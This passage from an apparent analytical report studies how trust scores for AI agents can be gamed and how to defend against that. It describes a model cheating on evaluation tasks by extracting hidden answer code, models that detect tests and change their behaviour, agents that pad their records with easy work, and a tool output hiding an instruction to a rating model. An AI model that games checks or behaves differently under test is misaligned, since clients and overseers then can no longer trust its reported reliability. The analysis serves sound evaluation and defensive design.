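An issuer that runs no agents can still profit when clients delegate. A marketplace with a 10% commission earns 0.4 from each repair at a fee of 4. If it publishes its honest estimate of 0.76 for an agent, clients like the engineer will turn the agent down, and the marketplace will earn nothing from them. If it publishes 0.81 instead, it earns its commission on every job, while each client loses an average of 1.2.

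Clients may notice the overstatement, and poor agents may drive out good ones. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, 2025) models both effects. In the model, good sellers deliver and bad ones don't. The platform labels each seller "good" or "bad", with some error, and takes a commission on every sale. Buyers know how often the labels are wrong. Over time, sellers copy whichever behaviour earns more.

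Suppose a buyer gains 0.85 from a good seller and loses 1 to a bad one, the commission is 0.1, and 80% of good sellers have the good label. The platform then decides how many bad sellers should also have that label.

| | Strict platform | Lenient platform |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sellers with the good label | 10% | 60% |
| Share of sellers who are good | 84% | 70% |
| Visits that end in a sale | 84% | 87% |
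| Buyer's average gain per visit | 0.56 | 0.30 |

Leniency increases the platform's sales by about 3% and nearly halves the buyers' gain. The platform can't be much more lenient than this, because once about two thirds of bad sellers have the good label, honesty is no longer profitable, good sellers disappear and buyers leave.

The gain in sales depends on Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin's assumption that a buyer who is indifferent about buying tosses a coin. In both columns, there are just enough good sellers to make a buyer indifferent about buying from a seller with the bad label. But if she tosses a coin, good and bad sellers earn different profits, which should make one group grow. If buyers instead bought from badly labelled sellers at the rate that equalises the two profits, sales would fall from 93% under the strict labels to 81% under the lenient ones. The example shows that a platform can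 profit from leniency, but it is weak evidence that platforms generally do.

Accuracy also costs money. According to Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin, a platform may have little reason to pay for better labels and may even profit from spending money to make them worse. But if the platform can set its own commission, paying for accuracy can be the most profitable choice, because a high commission leaves good sellers with thin margins and the platform needs accurate labels to keep them.

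Unlike the buyers in the model, clients of AI agents rarely know an issuer's error rates. This makes leniency more tempting in the short run, because sales don't fall until clients have seen enough failures to become suspicious.

### Issuers that providers pay

A firm that sells a bond usually pays a credit rating agency to rate it, while the investors who rely on the rating pay nothing. An agency known to be strict risks losing business to a more generous one. An issuer of trust scores would face the same pressure if providers paid for its tests and could choose who ran them.

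A provider can inflate an agent's score by publishing only the best of several ratings, even if every issuer is honest. Suppose an agent succeeds 76% of the time, and an issuer tests it on 100 random tasks. It has about a 21% chance of passing at least 80. If the provider pays five issuers for independent tests and publishes only the best result, the chance of showing at least 80% rises to about 69%. The engineer would then see an honest test result but would still be likely to hire an agent below her threshold.

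Trust scores differ from bond ratings in several ways, some of which make inflated scores easier to detect. A bond may take years to default and most never do, so investors can wait a long time for evidence that a rating was too generous. Many agents finish their tasks within hours, so a busy marketplace could test a score against hundreds of outcomes in a month. A trust score is also a probability rather than a letter grade, which leaves less room to argue about what it meant.

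In other ways, agents are harder to rate than bonds. A bond's terms are mostly fixed when the firm sells it, but a provider can replace an agent's model the day after the test. A default is also usually public, while the client may be the only one who knows whether a repair succeeded, and she may find out long after the issuer has counted it as a success.

### Repeat business and competition

Sellers often behave better than these models predict, and the usual explanation is that they want customers to come back. Guo and Shmaya cite studies of online reviews that support this. Mayzlin and colleagues found that small and independent hotels are more likely to manipulate reviews than branded chains are, and Luca and Zervas found that chain restaurants are less likely to commit review fraud. A chain has more to lose from a scandal, but it may also need reviews less because customers already know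 its name.

Repeat business keeps a provider honest only if the future work it risks losing is worth more than the fee it gains by lying. A provider that expects a hundred more jobs from a client has much more reason to be careful than one that is short of cash, or that plans to replace its agent next month and start again under a new name. The Confidence Game suggests that even patient agents will bluff sometimes, so repeat business can reduce exaggeration without ending it.

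The client also has to be able to notice the lie. If an agent claims 95% and succeeds 70% of the time, ten jobs will usually reveal the problem. They will produce three failures on average, and an agent with a 95% success rate would fail three or more times in ten only about 1% of the time. If an agent claims 81% and succeeds 78% of the time, a client with one repair a week would need 13 years, or about 680 jobs, to measure its success rate to within three points, which is the size of the exaggeration.

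An issuer that pooled many clients' results could find the same gap within weeks. Without pooling, the agent that claims 95% can collect about 40 in fees from each new client before she gives up on it. Its provider doesn't need repeat clients as long as new ones keep arriving.

Competition also rewards honesty only if customers can check providers' past claims. Suppose an honest rival charges the same fee, succeeds 85% of the time and says so. The engineer would earn 21.5 per repair with the rival and 17 with the agent that claims 95%. If she sees only the two claims, she will choose the wrong one, and competition will push the honest provider to exaggerate too. If she can also see how often each provider's past claims came true, the honest provider has the advantage.

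The effect of competition between score issuers depends on who chooses the issuer. Clients who can compare issuers' records have reason to prefer the best calibrated one, but when providers choose and pay, more competition gives them more chances to find a lenient one.

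## How a calibrated score can itself be gamed

Issuers and providers can look well calibrated without fake feedback, because a forecaster can pass a calibration test on genuine outcomes while knowing very little about the tasks.

### Calibration without knowledge

The easiest way to game a calibrated score is to predict the agent's overall success rate for every task. On the usual measures, this even scores better than reporting each task's true chance of success. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider tasks whose true chances of success lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports each chance exactly will almost never give the same number twice. Each number is then compared with a single outcome, 0 or 1, so the expected calibration error is at least 1/3. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time has an error of about 0.04 on 100 tasks.

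Sorting the forecasts into bins doesn't solve this. Hartline and colleagues prove that under every calibration measure known at the time, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes. Averaging puts all the forecasts in one bin, where overstatements on some tasks cancel understatements on others instead of adding up across separate bins.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing even the overall rate. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who picks the outcomes. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can predict each forecast and choose a success whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and a failure otherwise. Every forecast is then at least 0.5 away from the observed frequency. But if the forecaster can randomise, it can bring its forecasts as close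 to the observed frequencies as it likes, on any sequence of outcomes.

One simple way to get a nearly calibrated record without looking at the tasks uses only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Suppose that tasks forecast at 0.6 have so far succeeded too often, and tasks forecast at 0.7 too rarely. The forecaster picks one of these two numbers at random, with odds that depend on the size of the two errors. A success would worsen the record if the forecast was 0.6 and improve it if the forecast was 0.7, while a failure would do the reverse. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel on average, and spacing the forecasts more closely makes the remaining error smaller.

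Adding more calibration tests doesn't close the loophole in principle. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows the list of tests in advance can pass all of them at once, even if the list is countably infinite. In practice, the trick is slow because the error bound for Foster and Vohra's method shrinks only with the cube root of the number of tasks, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many tasks. The forecaster must also learn each outcome before making the next forecast. A provider that wants faster results would do better to report the overall rate.

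### Measures that reward the truth

A calibration measure is truthful if a forecaster minimises its expected penalty by reporting what it believes. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) found in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* that the common measures are far from truthful. In one of their examples, tasks arrive in threes, and the forecaster knows that the first has an even chance of success, the second will fail and the third will succeed.

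Suppose tasks come in groups of three, where the first has an even chance of success, the second is sure to fail and the third is sure to succeed. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. After 100 groups, the number of successes among the first tasks will typically differ from 50 by about four or five, so the forecaster shows a small calibration error. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 for the first task. If that task succeeds, it says 0.5 again for the task that is sure to fail, and if it fails, it says 0.5 for the task that is sure to succeed. Every group then has one success and one failure at 0.5, so the calibration error is exactly zero. But half the time, the forecaster has told a client that a task sure to fail had an even chance.

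To counter this, Haghtalab and colleagues measure calibration on a random selection of the tasks, so the forecaster can't count on a correction landing in the same sample as the error it should cancel. Honest reports then come within a constant factor of the lowest possible penalty. Under the Brier score, honest reports get the lowest expected penalty exactly, but the score doesn't measure calibration alone. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) also uses random selection, for a measure that accounts for the decisions people base on the forecasts.

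Exact truthfulness is possible if the forecaster submits all its forecasts before seeing any outcome. Hartline and colleagues' measure draws a random cut-off between 0 and 1 and splits the tasks into those with forecasts below it and those with forecasts above it. It squares the total error on each side, adds the two squares, divides by T², where T is the number of tasks, and averages over all cut-offs. If task t has a true success probability of p_t, the expected result is

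(the same measure computed against the true probabilities) + (1/T²) Σ p_t(1 − p_t).

The forecasts don't affect the second term, and the first is zero for an honest forecaster, so no other forecasts can do better. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to more than two outcomes and reports that its rankings stay consistent when the number of bins changes.

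Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) prove in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that no useful calibration measure can be exactly truthful when outcomes arrive one at a time. Suppose that ten tasks with an even chance of success all fail, which happens about once in a thousand times, and that the next ten are sure to succeed. A forecaster who said 0.5 for the first ten will look better calibrated by saying 0.5 again than by honestly saying 1, because exactly half of the twenty tasks then succeed. The proof relies on such rare histories, so the gain from misreporting can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues also construct measures under which an honest forecaster's expected penalty is almost the lowest possible. The gap closes quickly as tasks accumulate, so the problem is close to solved for an issuer with thousands of outcomes.

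### Padding the record with certain tasks

Truthful measures assume a fixed list of tasks, but an agent can often choose its tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60% of hard repairs but claims a 0.9 chance of success on each. After 100 repairs, the overstatement is obvious. So for every hard repair, the agent adds three tasks it is certain to complete, such as correcting a spelling mistake on a web page, and claims 0.9 for those too. It then has 60 + 300 = 360 successes in 400 tasks, or 90%, which matches its claims.

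| | Hard tasks only, claim 0.9 | Hard tasks only, honest claim 0.6 | All 400 tasks, claim 0.9 | All 400 tasks, honest claims 0.6 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, all tasks together | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration error, by task type | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Neither overall calibration nor a posterior interval exposes the padding. Under a uniform prior, the interval runs from 0.87 to 0.93, which looks reassuringly narrow. Hartline and colleagues' measure also has the same expected value, 0.00015, for the padded claims as for honest claims on the same 400 tasks. It removes the reward for lying about a fixed set of tasks, but it doesn't penalize the padding here because the overstatements and understatements cancel exactly. If the issuer drew the tasks at random, the mix would vary and the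 padded claims would score slightly worse.

Checking calibration separately for each task type reveals the padding, because the claims are 30 points too high on hard repairs and 10 points too low on trivial ones. The Brier score reveals it only when compared with the 0.06 that honest claims would score on the same 400 tasks. Alone, the padded claims' score of 0.09 looks excellent, and it is better than the 0.24 of an honest agent that does only hard repairs. But the padded claims do no better than a flat forecast of the overall success rate, so they contain no information about which tasks will fail.

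AUROC detects only the crudest version of this gaming, in which the agent claims the same probability for every task. If the agent instead claims 0.91 for trivial tasks and 0.89 for hard ones, its AUROC rises to 0.92. Both claims fall in a bin from 0.85 to 0.95, where its calibration error is only 0.005. Its Brier score of 0.087 is still clearly worse than the 0.06 it would get by reporting its true probabilities.

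The agent can also adjust the padding to its luck. With s successes in n hard tasks and a claim of c, the number of certain tasks it needs is

k = (cn − s)/(1 − c).

If only 55 of the 100 hard repairs succeed, instead of 60, the agent needs 350 trivial tasks rather than 300 to support a claim of 0.9. The strategic forecaster in Haghtalab and colleagues' example uses the same trick, and here the easy jobs serve as the correction. Higher claims take many more trivial tasks. With 60 successful repairs, a claim of 0.99 would take 3,900.

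The check by task type works only if the provider can't choose the labels. A provider that files spelling corrections under "code repair" will pass it. An issuer could look instead at how often other agents succeed at the same tasks, because success at a task that every agent completes is little evidence of skill. The engineer with the login fault believes the 0.9 score, delegates hard repairs and loses an average of 6 on each.

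### Taking only easy work

An agent can also avoid hard tasks altogether. Tomašev and colleagues discuss an immutable ledger that would record the result of every completed task, but they warn that an agent could still inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

An agent can also game a calibrated score by choosing which jobs to accept, which, unlike padding, requires no false claim. If an agent succeeds at 90% of routine repairs and 50% of hard ones, and accepts only routine ones, a score of 0.9 is accurate for the work it has done. But if the agent then accepts a hard repair because the fee is good, a client who relies on that score will expect a 90% chance of success when the real chance is 50%. Separate scores for routine and hard repairs would show that the agent has no record on hard ones, but it could still read each request and decline those that look messy within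 either type.

An agent can have good reasons to decline work. Turning down repairs it would probably fail saves clients money, and a client whose job it has accepted can reasonably rely on its record with accepted jobs. The score misleads only if the agent becomes less selective. To detect that, an issuer would need to record refusals. A record of 190 successes in 200 accepted jobs is a weaker guide to the next job if the agent's acceptance rate has just risen from 40% to 90%.

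Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. This gives an agent less room to look reliable by picking easy work, though it could still earn the legal translation credential on short, standard contracts.

### Testing many variants and publishing one

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry statistical model converts the votes into a score for each language model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some providers tested many private variants there and published only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to the release of Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

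As with publishing the best of several issuers' results, testing several variants raises the published score even if all of them are equally good. If chance gives each measured score a standard error of σ, the best of m variants will exceed its true score by an average of σ × E(m), where E(m) is the expected maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation

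E(m) ≈ (0.2069 ln(ln m) + 0.942)⁴.

The table shows it applied to the Arena, with a standard error of 11 points, and to agents that succeed at 76% of tasks and are each tested on 100.

| Variants tested | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E(m) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 |
| Average excess in Arena points | 0 | 6 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| Average best success rate | 76% | 78% | 81% | 82% | 84% | 85% |

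The 11 points come from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with 95% intervals of about ±21, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the intervals overlap. With intervals that wide, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so the gap is unremarkable. But a provider could still have published the higher score and withdrawn the lower one.

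The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, and they report about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replies that the simulation depends on an arbitrary spread of scores, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. If the gain comes only from luck, the formula supports LMArena's estimate. At 3,000 votes the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would gain about 14 points. For luck to add 100 points with ten variants, the standard error would have to be 65 points.

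Gains that large require variants that really differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply from the Arena's side, argues that helping providers choose the best variant is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if the provider then releases the variant it tested. In April 2025, Meta's "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" turned out to be a version customised to appeal to human voters, according to an Arena statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025). The Arena then added the public version separately. By September 2025, its policy was to list only generally available models (LMArena, 2025).

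LMArena's other defence is that new votes keep arriving. If a provider chose among 27 equal variants after 1,000 votes each, the winner's score would be too high by 22 points on average. That excess would fall to about 7 points after 2,000 fresh votes, and to zero if the leaderboard dropped the old ones. LMArena has said it will mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrive if the provider tested more than ten models in parallel. Willison objects that hiding the rejected variants' scores still rewards gaming and conceals how well providers are doing at building useful models.

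Frequent testing also lets a provider learn what is on the test. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena answers that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by a language model, so the result doesn't carry over to live voting. But an issuer's test with a fixed set of tasks is much closer to ArenaHard than to the live Arena.

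### Changing the product after the test

After an honest test, a provider can substitute a cheaper model under the same name for only some jobs. If agent B succeeds at 94% of repairs and the cheaper model at 50%, the provider could send 31% of jobs to the cheaper model and still keep the average above 80%. If it sent 10%, the average would be 89.6%, and a client would need nearly 200 outcomes to measure the success rate precisely enough to notice the difference.

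An auditor can look for signs of a substitute model in the text itself. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores each response by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it. It adjusts for temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's output varies, and then counts the responses that still look unusual. Other tests that tolerate the same legitimate settings had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests. The method needs sample responses from a copy of the advertised model that the auditor runs, which rules out most closed models.

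Audits must also distinguish a swapped model from an honest adjustment. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different base model in 78% of trials and a small temperature change in only 8%, but it also flagged a change in the same model's reasoning effort in 61%. The test is meant to ignore such adjustments, but a client may want the warning, since an agent that reasons less may also succeed less often.

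Some changes alter only the software around the model. In Qu and colleagues' tests, that software greatly affected how often agents overstepped their limits. A provider could delete the instruction to ask before acting, or give the agent write access to a database, and its completion rate might even improve. An agent may also still recite a rule that it no longer follows. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes repeating behavioural tests after a change of model and comparing what the agent promises with what it does under pressure.

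Many updates are improvements that providers announce, but an old score can mislead after these too. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of four families of open models, notes that buyers keep using old trust scores in procurement reviews and dashboards without setting a date to retest, although new generations in its sample came out at most nine months apart.

### Performance that differs under test

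A score can also be wrong because the product works differently during the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognise benchmark questions and send only those to the advertised model. The model itself can also cause the difference. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced models detected that they were being evaluated, and others in which they adjusted their behaviour in response. Because these experiments took place in controlled settings, they show that models can do this, but not how often they do.

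In both cases, if an agent succeeds at 95% of recognisable tests and 75% of ordinary jobs, more such tests will only narrow the issuer's interval around 0.95. The issuer can find the gap by comparing test results with checked outcomes from ordinary clients, or by using test tasks that look like ordinary work.

### One model, three results

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had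 tested with the same standard software.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

All three results come from the same runs of the same model, yet the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval around 11.3 hours doesn't reach 71 hours because it accounts for chance but not for the choice of rule. METR considers none of the three results robust.

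A success rate can depend on the counting rule in the same way. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 repairs properly, fails 12 and gets 18 past the tests by cheating. Its success rate is 70% if the issuer counts cheating as failure, 85% if the issuer excludes those repairs and 88% if the issuer counts cheating as success. The engineer should hire it under the last two rules but not the first. Calibration doesn't determine which rule is right, because each rule defines its own outcomes and an issuer could publish a perfectly calibrated score under any of them.

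For a client who needs a working login service, a repair that passes the tests without fixing the service is a failure. Excluding such cases also distorts the sample if agents cheat mostly on hard tasks, and METR lost its data on several informative long tasks by doing so. Counting them as failures may understate what the model could do if cheating were impossible, but the client is paying for what the model actually does. Under all three rules, undetected cheating counts as success, so an issuer that checks less carefully will publish a higher score.

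## Rules that make gaming cost more than it earns

Gaming a score is profitable when the extra work it brings in is worth more than the gaming costs. On the Base blockchain, 200 fake ratings cost only about $0.54. A platform can make fake ratings more expensive or limit their effect, but every rule that does so also burdens honest providers and clients.

### Ratings that require a payment

The simplest rule is to accept ratings only from accounts that have paid the agent. Ethereum's draft of ERC-8004 has a field for proof of payment, with the payer, the recipient and the transaction number, but raters can leave it empty. Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task. If that is impractical at first, they want the registry to count ratings with evidence separately from those without it.

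Requiring a paid job for each rating works well against slander. In the earlier example, the 23 ratings of zero that pulled an agent below 90 cost about six cents. If each rating requires a job at a fee of 4, they cost 92, and most of that money goes to the slandered agent.

Self-promotion is harder to stop, because a provider that hires itself through a second account gets its fee back, minus the marketplace's commission and the transaction charges. At a 10% commission on a fee of 4, each fake job costs 0.4, so 200 fake ratings cost about 80. A real job brings in 3.6 after commission, so 23 extra jobs cover that cost, ignoring the cost of running the agent. If clients pay agents directly, fake ratings are nearly free again because the provider pays only the transaction charges.

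The provider could also sell itself 200 jobs at one cent each, for a total commission of 0.2. To prevent this, a registry can weight ratings by the amount paid, which is one of Xiong and colleagues' proposals. A provider with 2,000 in genuine payments then needs 800 in fake payments to raise its average from 86 to 90, and it pays a commission of 80 however it divides them. But one client with a large job can outweigh dozens with small ones.

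If ratings require a payment record, honest clients who used a free service or paid from another account can't leave ratings, and the public record shows who hired whom. For free tools, a platform could link ratings to use instead. Chard and colleagues wrote an add-on for the coding agent Claude Code in which a small model rates every web search and tool call from an excerpt of the result. A tool could hide an instruction to the rating model in its output, so the rating guide gives such attempts the lowest score. But the add-on runs on the client's side, so a provider posing as a client could still submit invented ratings.

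### Medians and limits per rater

An issuer can also reduce the influence of fake ratings by changing how it combines ratings. An attacker can move a mean anywhere with a single extreme rating, but needs about as many ratings as honest clients have submitted to fully control a median. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest ratings before averaging.

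Suppose an agent has four ratings of 84, four of 88 and four of 92, so its mean and median are both 88. Adding a rating of −155,000 would pull the mean far below zero but leave the median at 88. If ratings can't exceed 100, though, the median offers little extra protection against inflated scores. Raising the score to 90 takes three fake ratings of 100 with a mean and four with a median. Raising it to 95 takes 17 with a mean but only 12 with a median, because the median jumps to 96 when fake ratings equal honest ones in number.

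Medians also don't work for success rates. If each outcome is 0 or 1, every agent that succeeds more than half the time has a median of 1. A trimmed mean has a similar problem. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of agent B's 500 outcomes removes all 30 failures and raises its success rate from 94% to 100%.

An issuer could instead calculate a success rate for each client and take the median of those rates, which a minority of false clients can't control. But the median hides failures that affect only some clients. If an agent succeeds at 94% of jobs for 15 clients and 50% for ten others, the median is 94%, but the average is 76%, below the engineer's threshold.

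Xiong and colleagues also recommend limiting how much each rater can contribute, which would have neutralized the account that rated one agent 1,181 times. They would apply the limit to each group of accounts with a common funder, because a provider can open more accounts. They would also extend the ban on rating one's own agent to accounts that share the owner's funding. An attacker would then need separate sources of money, but strangers who bought their first currency at the same exchange would also have to share one limit.

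### AgentValve and limits on borrowed trust

*AgentValve* proposes a payment protocol in which creating more accounts doesn't increase what honest clients can lose at any one time. Each participant extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A payment goes through only if the chains of trust connecting the client to the provider can carry the full amount.

Suppose two honest agents each trust a dishonest provider up to 10, and the provider creates four fake agents that trust one another up to 1,000. Any payment from an honest client to one of the five still has to pass through one of the two limits of 10, so honest clients can have at most 20 at risk at any moment. In general,

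F ≤ C,

where F is the most that honest participants can lose at that moment and C is the total trust they have extended to dishonest ones.

When a client pays, the protocol reserves that amount of trust on every link in the chain, so no other payment can use it. If she reports success, the protocol releases the reserved trust and raises her direct limit for the provider by the price of the job. If she reports failure, the reserved trust is permanently lost. If she reports nothing by the deadline, the protocol releases the trust and changes nothing else.

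The bound doesn't cover losses over time. A provider can do ten honest repairs at 4 each, earn 40 in trust from a client, and then take 40 for work it never does. The paper acknowledges that if clients notice faults only after the deadline, the provider keeps its trust and can cheat them again.

The evaluation used a network of 1,055 participants and 1,628 links, built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. The researchers marked five regions as dishonest and added up to 10,000 fake identities to each. The amount at risk stayed at the original limit, but it grew 10,000-fold under two simpler rules based on the number or value of positive ratings. This confirms that the limit holds when honest agents' trust is fixed, but real attackers would also try to win more of that trust.

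An honest newcomer has to buy its first trust from a "TrustRoot", a participant the protocol assumes to be honest. Each unit of trust costs one unit of money, which the newcomer doesn't get back. A new coding agent whose first repair job has a fee of 4 must pay that whole fee for the trust it needs to accept the job. It can reuse the trust after every successful job, so it pays only once. Registering and joining add roughly $0.06 to $0.28 in transaction charges at the paper's prices.

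A fraudster pays the same entry price, so a single theft of 4 only breaks even. But if half of its victims don't report in time, it can steal twice, on average, for each entry payment.

Refused payments may be a bigger burden for honest participants. Of 100 sample requests on the Ethereum network, 50 went through when the protocol allowed up to eight chains of up to ten links, and 13 when it allowed a single chain of up to two links. For 44 of the requests, the network didn't contain enough trust to carry the payment at all. On a simulated network of 8,192 participants with six outgoing links each, 99% went through with two chains of up to ten links, so refusals should become rarer if the real market grows much denser.

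The protocol limits fraud, but it doesn't screen out poor agents. If an agent succeeds at 60% of its jobs for a client, successes raise its limit more often than failures lower it, so the limit keeps growing. The engineer would still need its probability of success to know not to hire it.

### Stakes and random audits

A stake is money that a provider deposits before a job and loses if an audit shows that it cheated. Suppose cheating gains the provider g, an audit catches it with probability d, and a provider that fails an audit keeps none of the gain. With a stake of S, cheating earns an average of (1 − d)g − dS, so it doesn't pay if

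S ≥ g(1 − d)/d.

If d is 5%, the stake must be 19 times the gain, or 20 times if the provider can keep the gain even after failing an audit.

Suppose agent B's provider can save 2 per repair by secretly using a cheaper model. In the table, an audit costs 5, always detects the switch, and wrongly flags 2% of the honest jobs it examines. The provider's stake stays locked for 30 days. All amounts are per job.

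| Share of jobs audited | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake needed | 198 | 38 | 8 | 2 |
| Cost of audits | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Cost of locking up the stake, at 10% interest a year | 1.63 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Cost of locking up the stake, at 30% interest a year | 4.88 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Average wrongful penalty | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

With 5% audits, the total cost per job is 0.60 for a provider that borrows at 10% and 1.23, nearly a third of its fee of 4, for one that borrows at 30%. Small providers are more likely to pay the higher rate. They also benefit less from sharing a stake across jobs. If one conviction forfeits a shared stake, a provider with 100 open repairs must stake about 191 in total, or roughly 2 per job, to remove the gain from cheating on any number of them. A provider with one open repair must stake 38.

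Wrongful penalties cost little on average, but each one is large. With 5% audits, an honest provider loses 38, almost ten jobs' fees, in about one job in 1,000. A large provider can absorb that loss more easily than a small one.

The penalty should be for cheating rather than for failure. If a provider lost 38 for every failed repair that an auditor checked, then at a 5% audit rate the average penalty per repair would be 0.95 for hard repairs with a 50% success rate and 0.19 for routine ones with a 90% success rate. Agents would then have another reason to accept only easy work.

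Auditors must also choose which jobs to check. Under Ethereum's draft, the agent's owner requests a check and names the validator, so a provider can submit its best work to a friendly validator. The draft leaves penalties to other protocols. If auditors recognize only half of all substitutions, d falls from 5% to 2.5% and the required stake rises from 38 to 78.

Tomašev and colleagues propose relying on complaints as well. The provider posts a stake, and the job counts as a success unless the client challenges it within a set period and deposits a matching bond. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of people or AI agents decides.

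The size of the bond affects who complains. If the engineer risks 38 to recover a fee of 4, she should complain only if she is more than 90% sure of winning. If the winner takes the loser's deposit, a 50% chance is enough, but rivals then have more reason to report false failures. Tomašev and colleagues list false reports among the threats to such markets. They also warn that safety could become a luxury good if strong assurance is expensive, and they recommend a minimum level of reliability for all users.

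### Paying clients to rate honestly

Audits help little with matters of opinion, such as whether an agent explained its repair clearly. Private ratings can help, since clients on the labour market were candid until the platform began publishing averages. A platform could use private ratings only to decide which agents to audit, so that a bad rating would do little harm to an honest provider.

In 2005, the economists Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a method called peer prediction, which pays raters according to how well their ratings predict other raters' ratings. Suppose again that half of all agents succeed at 90% of jobs and half at 50%. A client whose job succeeded should expect the agent's job for the next client to succeed with probability 0.76, and a client whose job failed should expect 0.57.

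The issuer treats a client's good mark as a forecast that another client of the same agent will give a good mark with probability 0.76, and a bad mark as a forecast of 0.57. It compares the forecast with the mark of one such client, chosen at random, and charges the first client the squared error. If the other client is honest, a client whose job failed pays an average of 0.246 for an honest bad mark and 0.282 for a false good one. Honesty saves her only 0.036, so if flattering the provider is worth 1 to her, the charges must be about 28 times as large to keep her honest.

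There is also a dishonest equilibrium. If everyone else always gives good marks, a client pays 0.06 for a good mark and 0.19 for a bad one, so nobody gains by being honest alone. Clients prefer this outcome because they pay an average of 0.20 when everyone is honest. A provider with many fake accounts can have them all give good marks without persuading anyone.

The issuer could compare some marks with outcomes it has checked itself. But if everyone else always gives good marks, the issuer would have to use checked outcomes in about 78% of comparisons to make an honest bad mark worthwhile. If it checked that many outcomes, it would have little use for clients' marks.

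Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar way to check work, in which several agents judge a result and those that give the majority answer share a reward. This rewards the majority even when it is wrong. The three models in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, for example, usually agreed on their early forecasts and were usually wrong.

### Tests tied to a version

An issuer that runs its own tests doesn't have to rely on raters, but it must keep providers from learning the tasks. A provider can keep a copy of any task its agent attempts, so the issuer needs new tasks for each round. At a success rate near 80%, 100 tasks give a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so quarterly tests of that size would use 400 tasks a year for each kind of work. Testing all agents in the same week would let the issuer use the same tasks for all of them.

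The issuer could also pose as an ordinary client, hire agents and check their results, which would make the test harder to recognize. Hiring an agent for 400 such jobs a year at a fee of 4 each would cost 1,600, plus the cost of checking the results.

A test result applies only to the product that was tested, so the score should list the model, instructions, tools and permissions, and it should expire or lose most of its evidence when any of them changes. If someone detects the change, this rule prevents a provider from earning a score with a good model and then selling a cheaper one under the same score.

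When a reliable agent starts to fail, its ratings reveal the change only after clients have suffered from it. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that answered correctly at first and then always wrongly. Their system flagged 95% of them within the simulated period. The flagged agents then got little work, so the evidence against them faded. Other agents eventually hired them again, and new failures brought their scores back down.

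Hardware can provide earlier evidence. Tomašev and colleagues suggest running sensitive tasks in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can prove to a client which code it is running. An issuer could use the same proof to tie a score to the code it tested. The proof would not cover a model that the agent calls on another company's servers.

Under strict expiry, a provider that fixes bugs every week would rarely have a valid score, or might delay the fixes to keep one. A short retest after small changes would reduce this problem, though the issuer would have to decide which changes are small.

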